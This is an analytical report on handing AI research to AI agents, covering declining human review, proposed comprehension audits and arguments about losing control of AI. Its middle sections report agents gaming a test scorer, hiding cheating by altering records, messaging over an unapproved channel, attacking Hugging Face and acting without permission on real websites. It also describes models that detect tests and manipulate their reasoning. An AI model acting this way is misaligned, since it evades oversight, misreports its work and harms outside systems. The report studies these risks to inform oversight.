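The experiment is small, and because the quiz came straight after the task, it can't show what people would have known a month later. It also measures how well people learn something new, not whether experts forget what they know, so it supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators more than her worry about the current one. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant.

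Relying on an AI model instead of learning Trio is reasonable for a throwaway script, but less so for code that a company protects by having people review it, because the people who had the assistant write everything scored 39% when tested on programs they had finished minutes earlier.

### Code grew faster than comments

Bodkin and colleagues analysed public AI software projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub to see whether human review is declining in practice. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change, and colleagues can comment on particular lines before someone merges it.

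In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments for every thousand lines of code. By June 2026 they wrote 1.82 if the change showed no trace of AI and 1.44 if it did. Yet the share of changes that received a review stayed close to 80% for work without traces of AI. Bodkin and colleagues count a change as reviewed if at least one other person submitted a formal review, even an approval with no comments, so a company that tracked only this share would miss the drop in comments.

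The monthly figures can be added up to show what lies behind the fall. The totals below leave out accounts that submit changes in bulk:

| Changes that a person reviewed | January–March 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 37,000 | 95,000 |
| Lines of code | 13.6 million | 59.2 million |
| Reviewers' comments | 54,000 | 108,000 |
| Lines per change | 366 | 626 |
| Comments per change | 1.5 | 1.1 |
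| Comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Reviewers wrote twice as many comments, but the code they had to cover more than quadrupled, so comments per line fell. Some of the growth comes from new projects entering the data, although comments per line fell by a similar amount in the 332 projects that were active throughout. Comments per change fell by only about a fifth, so much of the drop per line comes from changes getting longer, but longer changes ought to need more comments.

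Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say, and code with fewer mistakes needs fewer comments. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody would read anyway. The fall is consistent with less careful reading but doesn't prove it.

Human review fell more sharply for accounts that merged changes in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, but nobody checked how many of them used AI. These accounts' share of merged changes rose from about 5% in early 2024 to 15% by the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of the accounts' changes at the start and only 20% in June 2026. In projects active throughout, people still reviewed 44% that month, so new projects explain much of the decline.

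Public projects may differ from the leading laboratories, where the evidence is mostly what individual researchers say. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues quote, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI describes researchers as losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive, and adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, says that people now have little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code about one generation of models earlier.

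One employee quoted by Anthropic hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These few remarks can't show how common this is, and people who worry about it are more likely to speak up. But the remarks come from people who work with the agents every day, and they match what Bainbridge predicted.

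Selsam's statement mainly concerns a different danger, that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is less informative. If that is right, reading the models' output becomes more important just as researchers are giving it up.

The amount to read is still growing. Between August and November 2026, the running time of OpenAI's agents rose from 3.1 to 5.7 workdays for each human workday. A researcher who spends two hours a day checking would have had 39 minutes for each agent-workday in August and 21 in November. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, expects people's role to shrink to reading experimental results and the reports that AI systems write about them. Such reports are a poor substitute for the work itself, since agents have written papers that didn't match their own code.

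### Letting AI do the reviewing

The obvious response is to have AI review the work that people no longer can. In Anthropic's study of past incidents on claude.ai, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that existing checks had missed, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer.

Using one to replace people is much riskier. Suppose that a company's programmers introduce 100 serious bugs, and its human reviewers catch 80 of them. The AI reviewer catches a third of the 20 that people miss:

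```
people only:            20 bugs reach users
people and AI:          20 × 2/3 ≈ 13 bugs reach users
AI only:                13 + the number it misses of the 80 that people catch
```

The company does better with AI alone only if the AI misses fewer than seven of those 80, which means catching more than about 92% of them. Anthropic's study can't show whether Claude would do that, because it covered only bugs that had slipped through. The one-third figure also leaves out false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

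The study also tested Claude mostly on mistakes made by humans. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code behind those incidents, but by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. An AI reviewer now mostly checks code from a similar model and may miss the same mistakes. The one-third figure could therefore be too high for today's code, though newer models are also better at finding bugs.

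Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to review Claude's instead. Many of its staff think Claude's code is already about as good. If Bainbridge is right, people would become worse at reviewing over time, because they learn to spot faults largely by writing and fixing code themselves. OpenAI similarly expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. They would then spend most of their day on difficult judgements and less of it on the routine work that prepares people to make them.

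Companies also use automatic systems to monitor what their agents do, but outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in 2026.

### A few questions at the right moments

People might need to review much less if they knew which decisions to look at. Liu and colleagues tested this with AutoResearchClaw, their automated research system, which turns an idea into a paper in 23 stages. They ran it on ten machine learning topics with different amounts of human input. Each paper received a score out of ten, and five counted as acceptable.

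| Human input | Papers finished | Average score | Acceptable papers, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Six important decisions | 8 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Eight points between phases | 7 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.2 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 25% without human input, 87.5% with input at six decisions and 50% with input at every stage. These percentages leave out topics on which the system failed to finish a paper. Across all ten topics, the system produced two acceptable papers without human input, seven with input at six decisions and five with input at every stage. With so few topics, the difference between seven and five could be luck, but the difference between seven and two is more convincing.

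On one topic, the system compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Without human input, all eight produced an error of exactly zero, which made the comparison worthless. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The resulting paper then passed the check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In the version with human input at six decisions, the system had guidance to make sure the methods gave different results, and it produced a usable comparison. The paper's score rose from four to eight.

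Liu and colleagues scripted the interventions in advance, however, so no person reviewed the work during these runs. The input at every stage consisted mostly of approvals, which gave the system no new information. The poor results from that input are therefore weak evidence of how a careful expert who reads every stage would do. Human reviewers also get tired or bored, which scripts do not. The experiment shows that good advice at the right moment helps, but not that busy people would notice the problem and give that advice.

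Another weakness is that the scores for the topic described above came from the system's own final quality check, which was also one of the six points that received human input. Liu and colleagues also report the amount of input inconsistently. In different places, they give six and 19 interventions for the best mode, and 23 and 29 for the mode with input at every stage.

Splitting the six decisions in half gave weaker results. Input given only before the experiment led to three acceptable papers, as did input given only afterwards. Early advice can stop the system from planning an experiment that is too large to finish. Late advice can stop it from claiming more than it found, but can't supply evidence that the experiment didn't produce.

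AutoResearchClaw can also pause for human review when it is uncertain. It learns from past approvals which stages need a person, so stages that people nearly always approve go ahead without review. This saves time if the approvals are well considered. But if a reviewer approved work without reading it, the system would learn to skip review, and nothing in the record would distinguish that reviewer from a careful one who found no faults.

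### Examining the people instead of the code

Approvals and comment counts don't show whether anyone understood the design. Bodkin and colleagues propose checking this with a comprehension audit, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

The auditors choose one contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. The contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes made by hundreds of agents. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it, however much AI did. They get short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. They can use software to find and display the code, but they must answer questions without AI.

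At least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and the reasons for the main decisions. It needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can.

Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example, written with the help of a Claude model. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coworkers have reviewed every change to the code, and the team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the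 completed runs, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

The company must then stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and shown that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, all of it loses permission to release, and the company has to withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

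The audit measures whether people understand their work, so a company would still need other checks on whether the work is right. In a second invented example, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and draws a faulty conclusion from the second run. The engineer logs the cause as unresolved but never enters it in the bug-tracking system. The team still passes the audit because the engineer can explain these decisions.

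### Cost, cramming and other objections

The meetings would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or around 1,000 hours, but only about 150 hours from the laboratory's staff. The main difficulty is finding auditors who know as much about AI research as the people they question, because very few such people work outside the laboratories. The estimate leaves out the cost of stopping a release after a failure, which could be far larger than the cost of the audits.

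A company can audit only a small sample of its work, so the method is better at revealing a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a particular mistake. The chance that 17 random audits include at least one failure depends on how common failures are:

```
25% of contributions would fail:   1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 99%
 5% of contributions would fail:   1 − 0.95^17 ≈ 58%
```

Seventeen audits per quarter would almost certainly reveal the problem if people no longer understood 25% of the work, but would miss it in about 40% of quarters if people failed to understand only 5% of contributions. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing suspicious cases, such as work from a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers comment less.

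An engineer might cram for the audit meeting overnight with help from an AI model. Short notice limits this but doesn't prevent it. Follow-up questions help because a rehearsed explanation often fails at the second or third "why". Auditors also look for notes and decisions from the time of the work, since the team is supposed to have understood it before approving it. A team that crams successfully does at least understand the audited contribution by the end, but its pass would be misleading evidence of how well it understood the work that nobody audited.

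Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer that laboratories not choose their own auditors, but today's outside evaluators rely largely on laboratories' voluntary cooperation. A laboratory that feared falling behind its rivals could also weaken the rules, for example by allowing more preparation time or lowering the passing standard.

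A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work at all. If AI reviewers eventually find more flaws than people do, requiring an engineer to explain every design would slow research without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues reply that people should keep understanding the work until someone shows that AI review is adequate on its own, which nobody has yet done. Their argument is sound for important changes to a training recipe, but weak for a sorting routine that a computer can test exhaustively. Auditors with a limited budget would have little reason to select such a routine for review.

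The audits might also work partly by deterrence. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. An engineer who might have to explain a contribution to auditors has a reason to read it beforehand, even if they never ask about it.

All of this is still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a trial in which a failed audit would not stop any release. They concede that if the trial found no gaps, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit was too easy. One way to tell would be to audit some teams on work they had no part in, since those teams should fail.

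## Whether delegation could cost people control of AI development

The most serious objection to delegating AI research is that it might lead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems. Developers can usually fix a flaw that review missed once someone finds it, even if they have to retrain a model at great expense, but after a loss of control they could no longer do so. Some researchers fear that automated AI research could lead to this state without anyone choosing it.

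### The argument in four premises

Versions of the argument differ, but most rely on four steps:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors.
2. The successors inherit unwanted goals, or develop stronger ones.
3. People's checks on the research weaken as it speeds up.
4. By the time the fault shows, people can't reverse it.

An unwanted goal is a tendency to pursue something the developers didn't intend, such as getting a high score by any available means. A system can have one without being conscious or malicious. Researchers call a system with unwanted goals misaligned, and they call the work of preventing such goals alignment research.

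*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) identifies three risks: agents produce more than people can oversee, better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and automation helps research on AI's abilities more than research on alignment. The paper also cites a study in which 20 of the 25 leading AI researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These interviews show that the worry is common in the field, but they don't establish that it is correct.

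Evidence for one step of such an argument doesn't support the others, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Each number is the chance that a step happens if the earlier ones have:

```
worried reader:     0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 22%
sceptical reader:   0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.7%
```

These two readers disagree most about whether successors would inherit unwanted goals and whether people could recover. Their final estimates differ by a factor of about thirty. Even the sceptic's estimate would be high for a permanent catastrophe, and it excludes other dangers, such as deliberate misuse of AI.

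### How close AI is to building its successor

No laboratory has reached the first step. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 but did none of it autonomously. OpenAI reports that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote that month.

People inside the companies expect this to change soon. Lermen quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that internal results make him strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. Both men have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but their companies also benefit if investors believe them.

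How fast such a process would run is a separate matter. Lermen's simple model makes the rate of improvement proportional to current research ability, C. Adding an exponent, a, shows what the two sides disagree about:

```
dC/dt = k × C^a
```

Here k is a constant, and a measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Lermen's model is the case where a is 1. If the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, the next ones take:

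| a | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Each doubling is slower than the last |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | An explosion |

Nobody knows the value of *a*. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, gives arguments for both low and high values. On the pessimistic view, ten times more computing power might raise a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next tenfold increase only from 99% to 99.9%. Optimists reply that laboratories still find many small ways to use their chips better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated these gains at roughly a factor of four per year. The essay considers whether automated researchers might increase such gains tenfold, double them, raise them by a fifth or leave them unchanged, and describes the tenfold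 case as unlikely.

Exponential growth doesn't by itself mean that people are losing control. Lermen estimates that computing power doubles every seven months and that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. Together, these trends double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months. This growth happened while people were running the research.

AI also faces physical limits. Anthropic considers a future in which shortages of chips or electricity stall progress, though it thinks this unlikely. Even if AI fully automated its own development, it couldn't find out in a week what a drug does over decades of use. The newsletter essay adds that robots may need real-world data that automated researchers can't collect from inside a data centre. These limits would slow AI's effects on medicine and manufacturing more than its effects on software, which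 is where AI research happens.

People could also keep making the main decisions even if AI did nearly all the work. OpenAI says its staff still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. According to the newsletter essay, dividing scarce chips between projects involves office politics and strategic compromises, which are much harder to automate than coding. This is a good reason to doubt that better coding agents will necessarily lead to full automation. But managers can make bad decisions if all they know about a project comes from agents' summaries.

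### Companies that want to close the loop

Some companies are trying to remove people from the cycle of AI improvement. Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million by May 2026 with fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026). In its launch statement, the company called AI that recursively improves itself the "fastest path to superintelligence". It plans to start with AI that improves AI and then move on to other sciences.

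Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, sums up the idea as "AI is code, and AI can code". In Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), he says that closing the loop "in a correct way" could automate the scientific method. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* reports the company's first public results, which are records on three benchmarks for training small models and writing fast code for chips. All three benchmarks have clear numerical scores, so the results provide little evidence about whether the system can choose worthwhile research.

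The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* describes an idea that Recursive co-founder Tim Rocktäschel borrows from the novelist Stanisław Lem: an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb. Recursive wants to use AI to get past this barrier. Lermen starts from the same observation but draws the opposite conclusion, because he fears what happens to oversight beyond that point.

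The founders acknowledge the danger. The laboratory of Jeff Clune, another co-founder, helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he describes "tremendous risks" and many sleepless nights over the question.

Sakana AI has set up a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement. It wants agents to write, test and verify the code of the models they run on, in an "autonomous self-upgrade cycle". The company has seen its own systems make changes that passed benchmarks but failed in use, and find ways around their constraints. It calls such failures the central engineering problem.

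Sakana AI also believes that self-improvement can work with modest computing power, so smaller countries could build their own advanced AI instead of depending on a few giant companies. If the company is right, a shortage of chips would slow self-improvement less than many sceptics expect. Many more organisations could then run a closed loop, and a safety rule that only the largest laboratories followed would protect people less.

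### From rare misbehaviour to inherited goals

A successor model could inherit a flaw through its training data without inheriting a goal. The goblins in OpenAI's models passed from one model to the next, but no model was trying to spread them. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour, which is rare today, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

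Whether it compounds depends on two opposing forces:

```
r = growth during training × share that developers fail to remove
rate after n generations = current rate × r^n
```

Suppose a model seriously misbehaves in one task in 10,000, and training each new model doubles that rate unless developers correct it. Without correction, the rate reaches about one task in ten after ten generations. If developers remove 40% of the problem in each generation, the rate is multiplied by r = 1.2 each time and rises to about six in 10,000. If they remove 60%, r is 0.8 and the rate falls to about one in 93,000. A modest difference in how well developers correct each model therefore determines whether the problem grows or shrinks.

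Pachocki gives reasons to think correction will be difficult. One common method, rewarding a model for behaving well during training, works on average, but the model may act differently in situations the training didn't cover. Another method builds on the well-behaved characters a model has learned from text. This can fail if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, because it may learn to compromise on good behavior to reach them.

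He also sees progress, and considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the improvement he describes came while people were leading the work, and he warns that alignment may not keep improving faster than general intelligence does.

Developers can also remove only the misbehaviour they detect, so the measured rate could fall while undetected misbehaviour grows. Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell whether this is happening.

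### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The best evidence about misaligned agents in a research setting is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, while they were taking a security test. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 of the agents' records and found that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass their answers off as honest solutions. Press accounts often describe the attack instead as a search for the test's answers.

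About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved. They also tried to hide their cheating by altering records of what they had done.

OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data had been affected. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It later acknowledged that earlier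 signals could have prompted a faster response.

The agents had also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, so the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. This makes the incident more relevant to delegation than an ordinary hack, because the company builds its next models on that infrastructure.

The incident strongly supports the claim that checks can fail when many agents work quickly. It is weaker evidence of lasting unwanted goals. OpenAI was running the models without the safeguards it uses for customers and had given them large budgets for tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the hardest 22%. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to shape a later model, and Pachocki notes that they followed one rule, which was not to manipulate people. But a future research agent will also have very hard tasks, a large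 budget and a score to reach.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's models behaved differently in their own incidents. During security exercises, Claude took harmful actions against real systems, but Anthropic found that it stayed on its assigned task, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to conceal what it had done. In some cases it tried to stop. Less reassuringly, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after staff edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real.

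Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a second set of cases on 9 October. In tests and internal work, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data and run commands on a server without permission. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and briefed the White House. It rated the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier attacks.

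The consequences for Anthropic were larger than the damage Claude caused. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

These cases look more like attempts to get around obstacles than a plan to gain power. The same habit would be hard to notice in an automated research laboratory, where an agent that works around a website's restriction might also work around a limit on its computing budget or a rule about which data it may use. Over thousands of tasks, small violations like these could make the laboratory's rules meaningless, even if no single incident was serious.

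### A trillion tokens a day

Lermen estimates how far automated research could outrun its reviewers. AI models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

```
10,000 agents × 1,000 tokens per second          ≈ 860 billion tokens a day
1,000 people × 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week ≈ 86 million words a day
```

The agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the number of agents grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's computing power, the ratio would reach about a million to one after four years. The number of agents is realistic, since Anthropic already runs about 30,000. The assumed writing speed is probably too high for most of them, especially while they wait for experiments, but at a tenth of that speed they would still write about 1,000 times as much as the people can read.

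Agents producing more work than people can read doesn't by itself mean that people lose control. A manager doesn't read every note a human team writes either. Random checks can reveal a common fault however much the agents produce, but they fail when a fault is very rare or when the agents make bad work look good. In both cases people need an automatic monitor they can trust.

Trust in one important monitor is declining. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, and he gives three causes:

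- Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents. Developers have to train those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Lermen adds a danger specific to delegation. An automated researcher might choose a design that reasons in numbers simply because it is faster than one that reasons in words. People could then no longer read the system's reasoning as a safety check.

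Monitors that examine a model's internal activity may replace some of what is lost. Lermen cites tests of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model mentioned being tested in only about 1% of cases, while internal probes found signs that it recognised the test in 29%. When researchers suppressed those signs, misbehaviour rose modestly. Internal probes can therefore detect much that written reasoning leaves out. Pachocki hopes to combine probes with monitoring of written reasoning, but still expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

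### Whether people could still go back

Developers who discover a misaligned model today can return to an older one, retrain it or pause. Lermen argues that they might have none of these options if the model were far more capable than people, because it could misrepresent its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

So far the options have worked. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the affected service and paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic did the same after its own incidents. But Axios adds that "neither is stopping", and the ability to stop is of little use to a company that feels it has to keep going. The response also came after the damage. A week's delay is tolerable when a new model takes months to build, but it would be much more serious if agents could build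 one in days.

Several things would have to go wrong before a late response became an irreversible one. Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem as a gap:

```
gap = what AI systems can do − people's capacity to monitor, limit and interrupt them
```

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula only helps organise the question. A growing gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may still be strong enough, and even a constant gap may already be dangerous.

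On one view, handing decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they keep real decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A laboratory whose staff can still train a model without agents has such a replacement. If the staff lose those skills and the laboratory comes to distrust its agents, it would have to either keep using them or halt its research. By this reasoning, people could lose control gradually, without an attack or a single bad decision.

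To resist the people who own its data centres, a system would also need skills beyond AI research, such as hacking and persuasion. Toner and colleagues report that some experts at the 2025 workshop thought an AI capable of automating AI research would almost certainly be good at many other things. Others thought it would need costly data and practice in each new field, which would give governments time to respond. The July attack showed that research models can already hack, and Pachocki warns that agents able to break into computer systems can affect much of the world without a body.

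### Using automated research to make AI safer

A laboratory could assign its agents to work on the alignment problem. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. Anthropic imagines models that find solutions people have missed, or that are wise enough to halt development if they find none.

This argument has some historical support, because useful safety methods have often come out of general AI research. Pachocki's examples are training on human feedback, which made early assistants usable, and monitoring written reasoning, which became possible only with models that reason in writing. He also argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop other people's dangerous agents. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

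Lermen replies that agents will speed up work on capabilities rather than alignment. Success at coding is easy to score, and the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. No comparable score exists for honesty or willingness to accept correction, and researchers still disagree about what some of these terms should mean. An automated overseer would itself have to be aligned, so a laboratory would need to solve part of the alignment problem before it could safely delegate the rest.

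Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision supports both sides. Agents did real alignment research, but people had first defined a score for measuring progress on the problem, and the method transferred poorly to larger models. Automated alignment research therefore looks most promising where people can write a good test and check the result independently.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds Pachocki's position circular because he treats more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI while also calling for a slowdown. The two can be consistent if laboratories use models they can already monitor to build defences and delay the rest. Pachocki says that confidence in safety must limit how fast AI systems grow. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer,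 and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how" to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### Many services instead of one system

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes a network of specialised tools that people combine, each making some part of AI research easier. For example, researchers once worked out by hand how each new type of neural network should adjust its weights. Software then automated the mathematics, which let many more people build networks. AI improved at an increasing rate without any tool rewriting itself or needing its own goals, so Drexler thinks the usual picture of self-improvement is wrong.

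If AI development continues to be divided among separate services, there may be no single successor to inherit an unwanted goal. One service could propose chip layouts, another could test them, and people could replace either without rebuilding the rest. Drexler argues that such open, steerable arrangements are as useful as a single autonomous agent and less risky. He acknowledges a fear that the services will merge into one opaque system, but thinks current efforts to prevent this are probably adequate.

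His description fits AlphaEvolve well, since it has a separate evaluator and no control over its goal, but it fits the agents of late 2026 less well. A laboratory often uses copies of one general model for coding, testing and reviewing, so services that look separate can share the same flaws. The July attack also began with agents working on separate tasks, but hundreds of them found a way to cooperate. Separate services provide protection only if they run on sufficiently different models and have limited ways to communicate. Both requirements may be inconvenient for a company in a hurry.

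### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Toner and colleagues describe four pictures of how automation proceeds, which often led workshop participants to talk past one another:

| Model | What happens as AI does more of the research | People's role |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A productivity gain of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond | Falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but each advance yields too little to sustain the next | Shrinks, while AI's abilities level off |
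| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do set the pace | Remains close and active |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new tasks that AI can't yet do | Remains central, even if progress is fast |

Optimists, who expect fast AI progress, and sceptics, who doubt it, can each explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a lack of general intelligence, while optimists blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, optimists see a sign that progress will continue. Sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and score, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

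The evidence from 2026 does not settle this dispute. Anthropic's code-review bottleneck fits Amdahl's law, and its surplus of ideas resembles the expanding pie, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion can regard both as temporary.

Some observations would be harder to dismiss. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering, through experiments and ideas, to strategy. An early plateau would become less plausible if AI mastered each level faster than the last, and an explosion would become less plausible if people kept having to take on new kinds of work for years after AI had mastered experiments. The share of computing that a company gives to experiments designed by AI would also show how much its managers trust the agents' judgement.

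People would also need to know how readily research skills transfer to other fields to judge the risk of losing control. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data a model needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and whether that amount falls as AI research becomes more automated. They also propose tracking how long companies use their best models internally before releasing them, because outsiders could miss rapid progress during a long gap. Companies hold most of this information and release it voluntarily and in pieces.

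## Rules for when human review may be dropped

A laboratory can't wait for the experts to agree before deciding which designs its people still have to examine. The simplest rule compares what a review is likely to save with what it costs:

```
review the design if  p × c × L > R
```

Here p is the chance that a design still has a serious flaw after passing its automatic tests, and c is the chance that a reviewer would catch the flaw. L is the loss if nobody catches it, and R is the cost of the review, including any delay.

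### A code change and a chip

The table applies the test to a change in an app's code and to a chip design ready for manufacture. All the figures are invented.

| | Code change | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that review catches it (c) | 60% | 50% |
| Loss if nobody catches it (L) | $3,000 | $20 million |
| Cost of review (R) | $150 | $200,000 |
| Expected saving (p × c × L) | $36 | $500,000 |
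| Decision | Skip the review | Review |

The loss differs so much because only the code change is easy to undo. Review is worthwhile when p exceeds R / (c × L), which is 8.3% for the code change and 2% for the chip. The company doesn't need to know p precisely, because both decisions would stay the same if its estimate were wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

A company that skips routine review could still have an engineer examine one code change in 50, chosen at random, for an average of $3 per change. These checks would show whether p was still about 2% after the company switched to a new AI model.

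But this test can favor dropping review just because the reviewers are bad at it. Suppose the chip's reviewers have grown careless and now catch only 10% of flaws. The expected saving falls to $100,000, less than the review costs, so by this test the company should drop it. The sensible response would be to find better reviewers. A company that let its engineers' skills fade could use the same calculation to justify dropping what little review it still had.

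### When nobody can put a number on the loss

The test needs a figure for L, and for some designs there isn't one. Take a new recipe for training an AI model. A flaw in it would usually waste $1 million of computing, but in rare cases it might produce a model that does $10 billion of harm. Let p be 0.1%, c 50% and R $20,000:

```
rare outcome in 1% of flawed recipes:
    L ≈ $101 million    p × c × L ≈ $50,000    review
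rare outcome in 0.01% of flawed recipes:
    L ≈ $2 million      p × c × L ≈ $1,000     skip
```

Whether the review can be skipped depends on how often a flaw leads to disaster, which could be one time in 100 or one in 10,000. No such disaster has happened yet, so nobody has the data to tell which rate is right. A manager who wants to skip the review can assume the lower rate, and nobody can prove it wrong.

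A company that releases thousands of code changes can judge them by their average result, because the time it saves on the good ones makes up for the harm from the bad ones. The average doesn't help when a single loss would be irreversible, because later gains can't offset it. If each of 1,000 unreviewed decisions had a 0.1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of making all of them without such a loss would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

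The company also tends to count only its own losses, which can't exceed what it owns. The harm to everyone else could be far larger, so the company's L is too small from society's point of view. This is a good reason for outsiders to have some say in the rule.

### Human approval for every self-improvement

Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a fixed rule instead of a calculation. Bodkin and colleagues quote their statement, under which an AI system could copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approved and gave their "assistance". The rule would apply to this one kind of design however burdensome review is.

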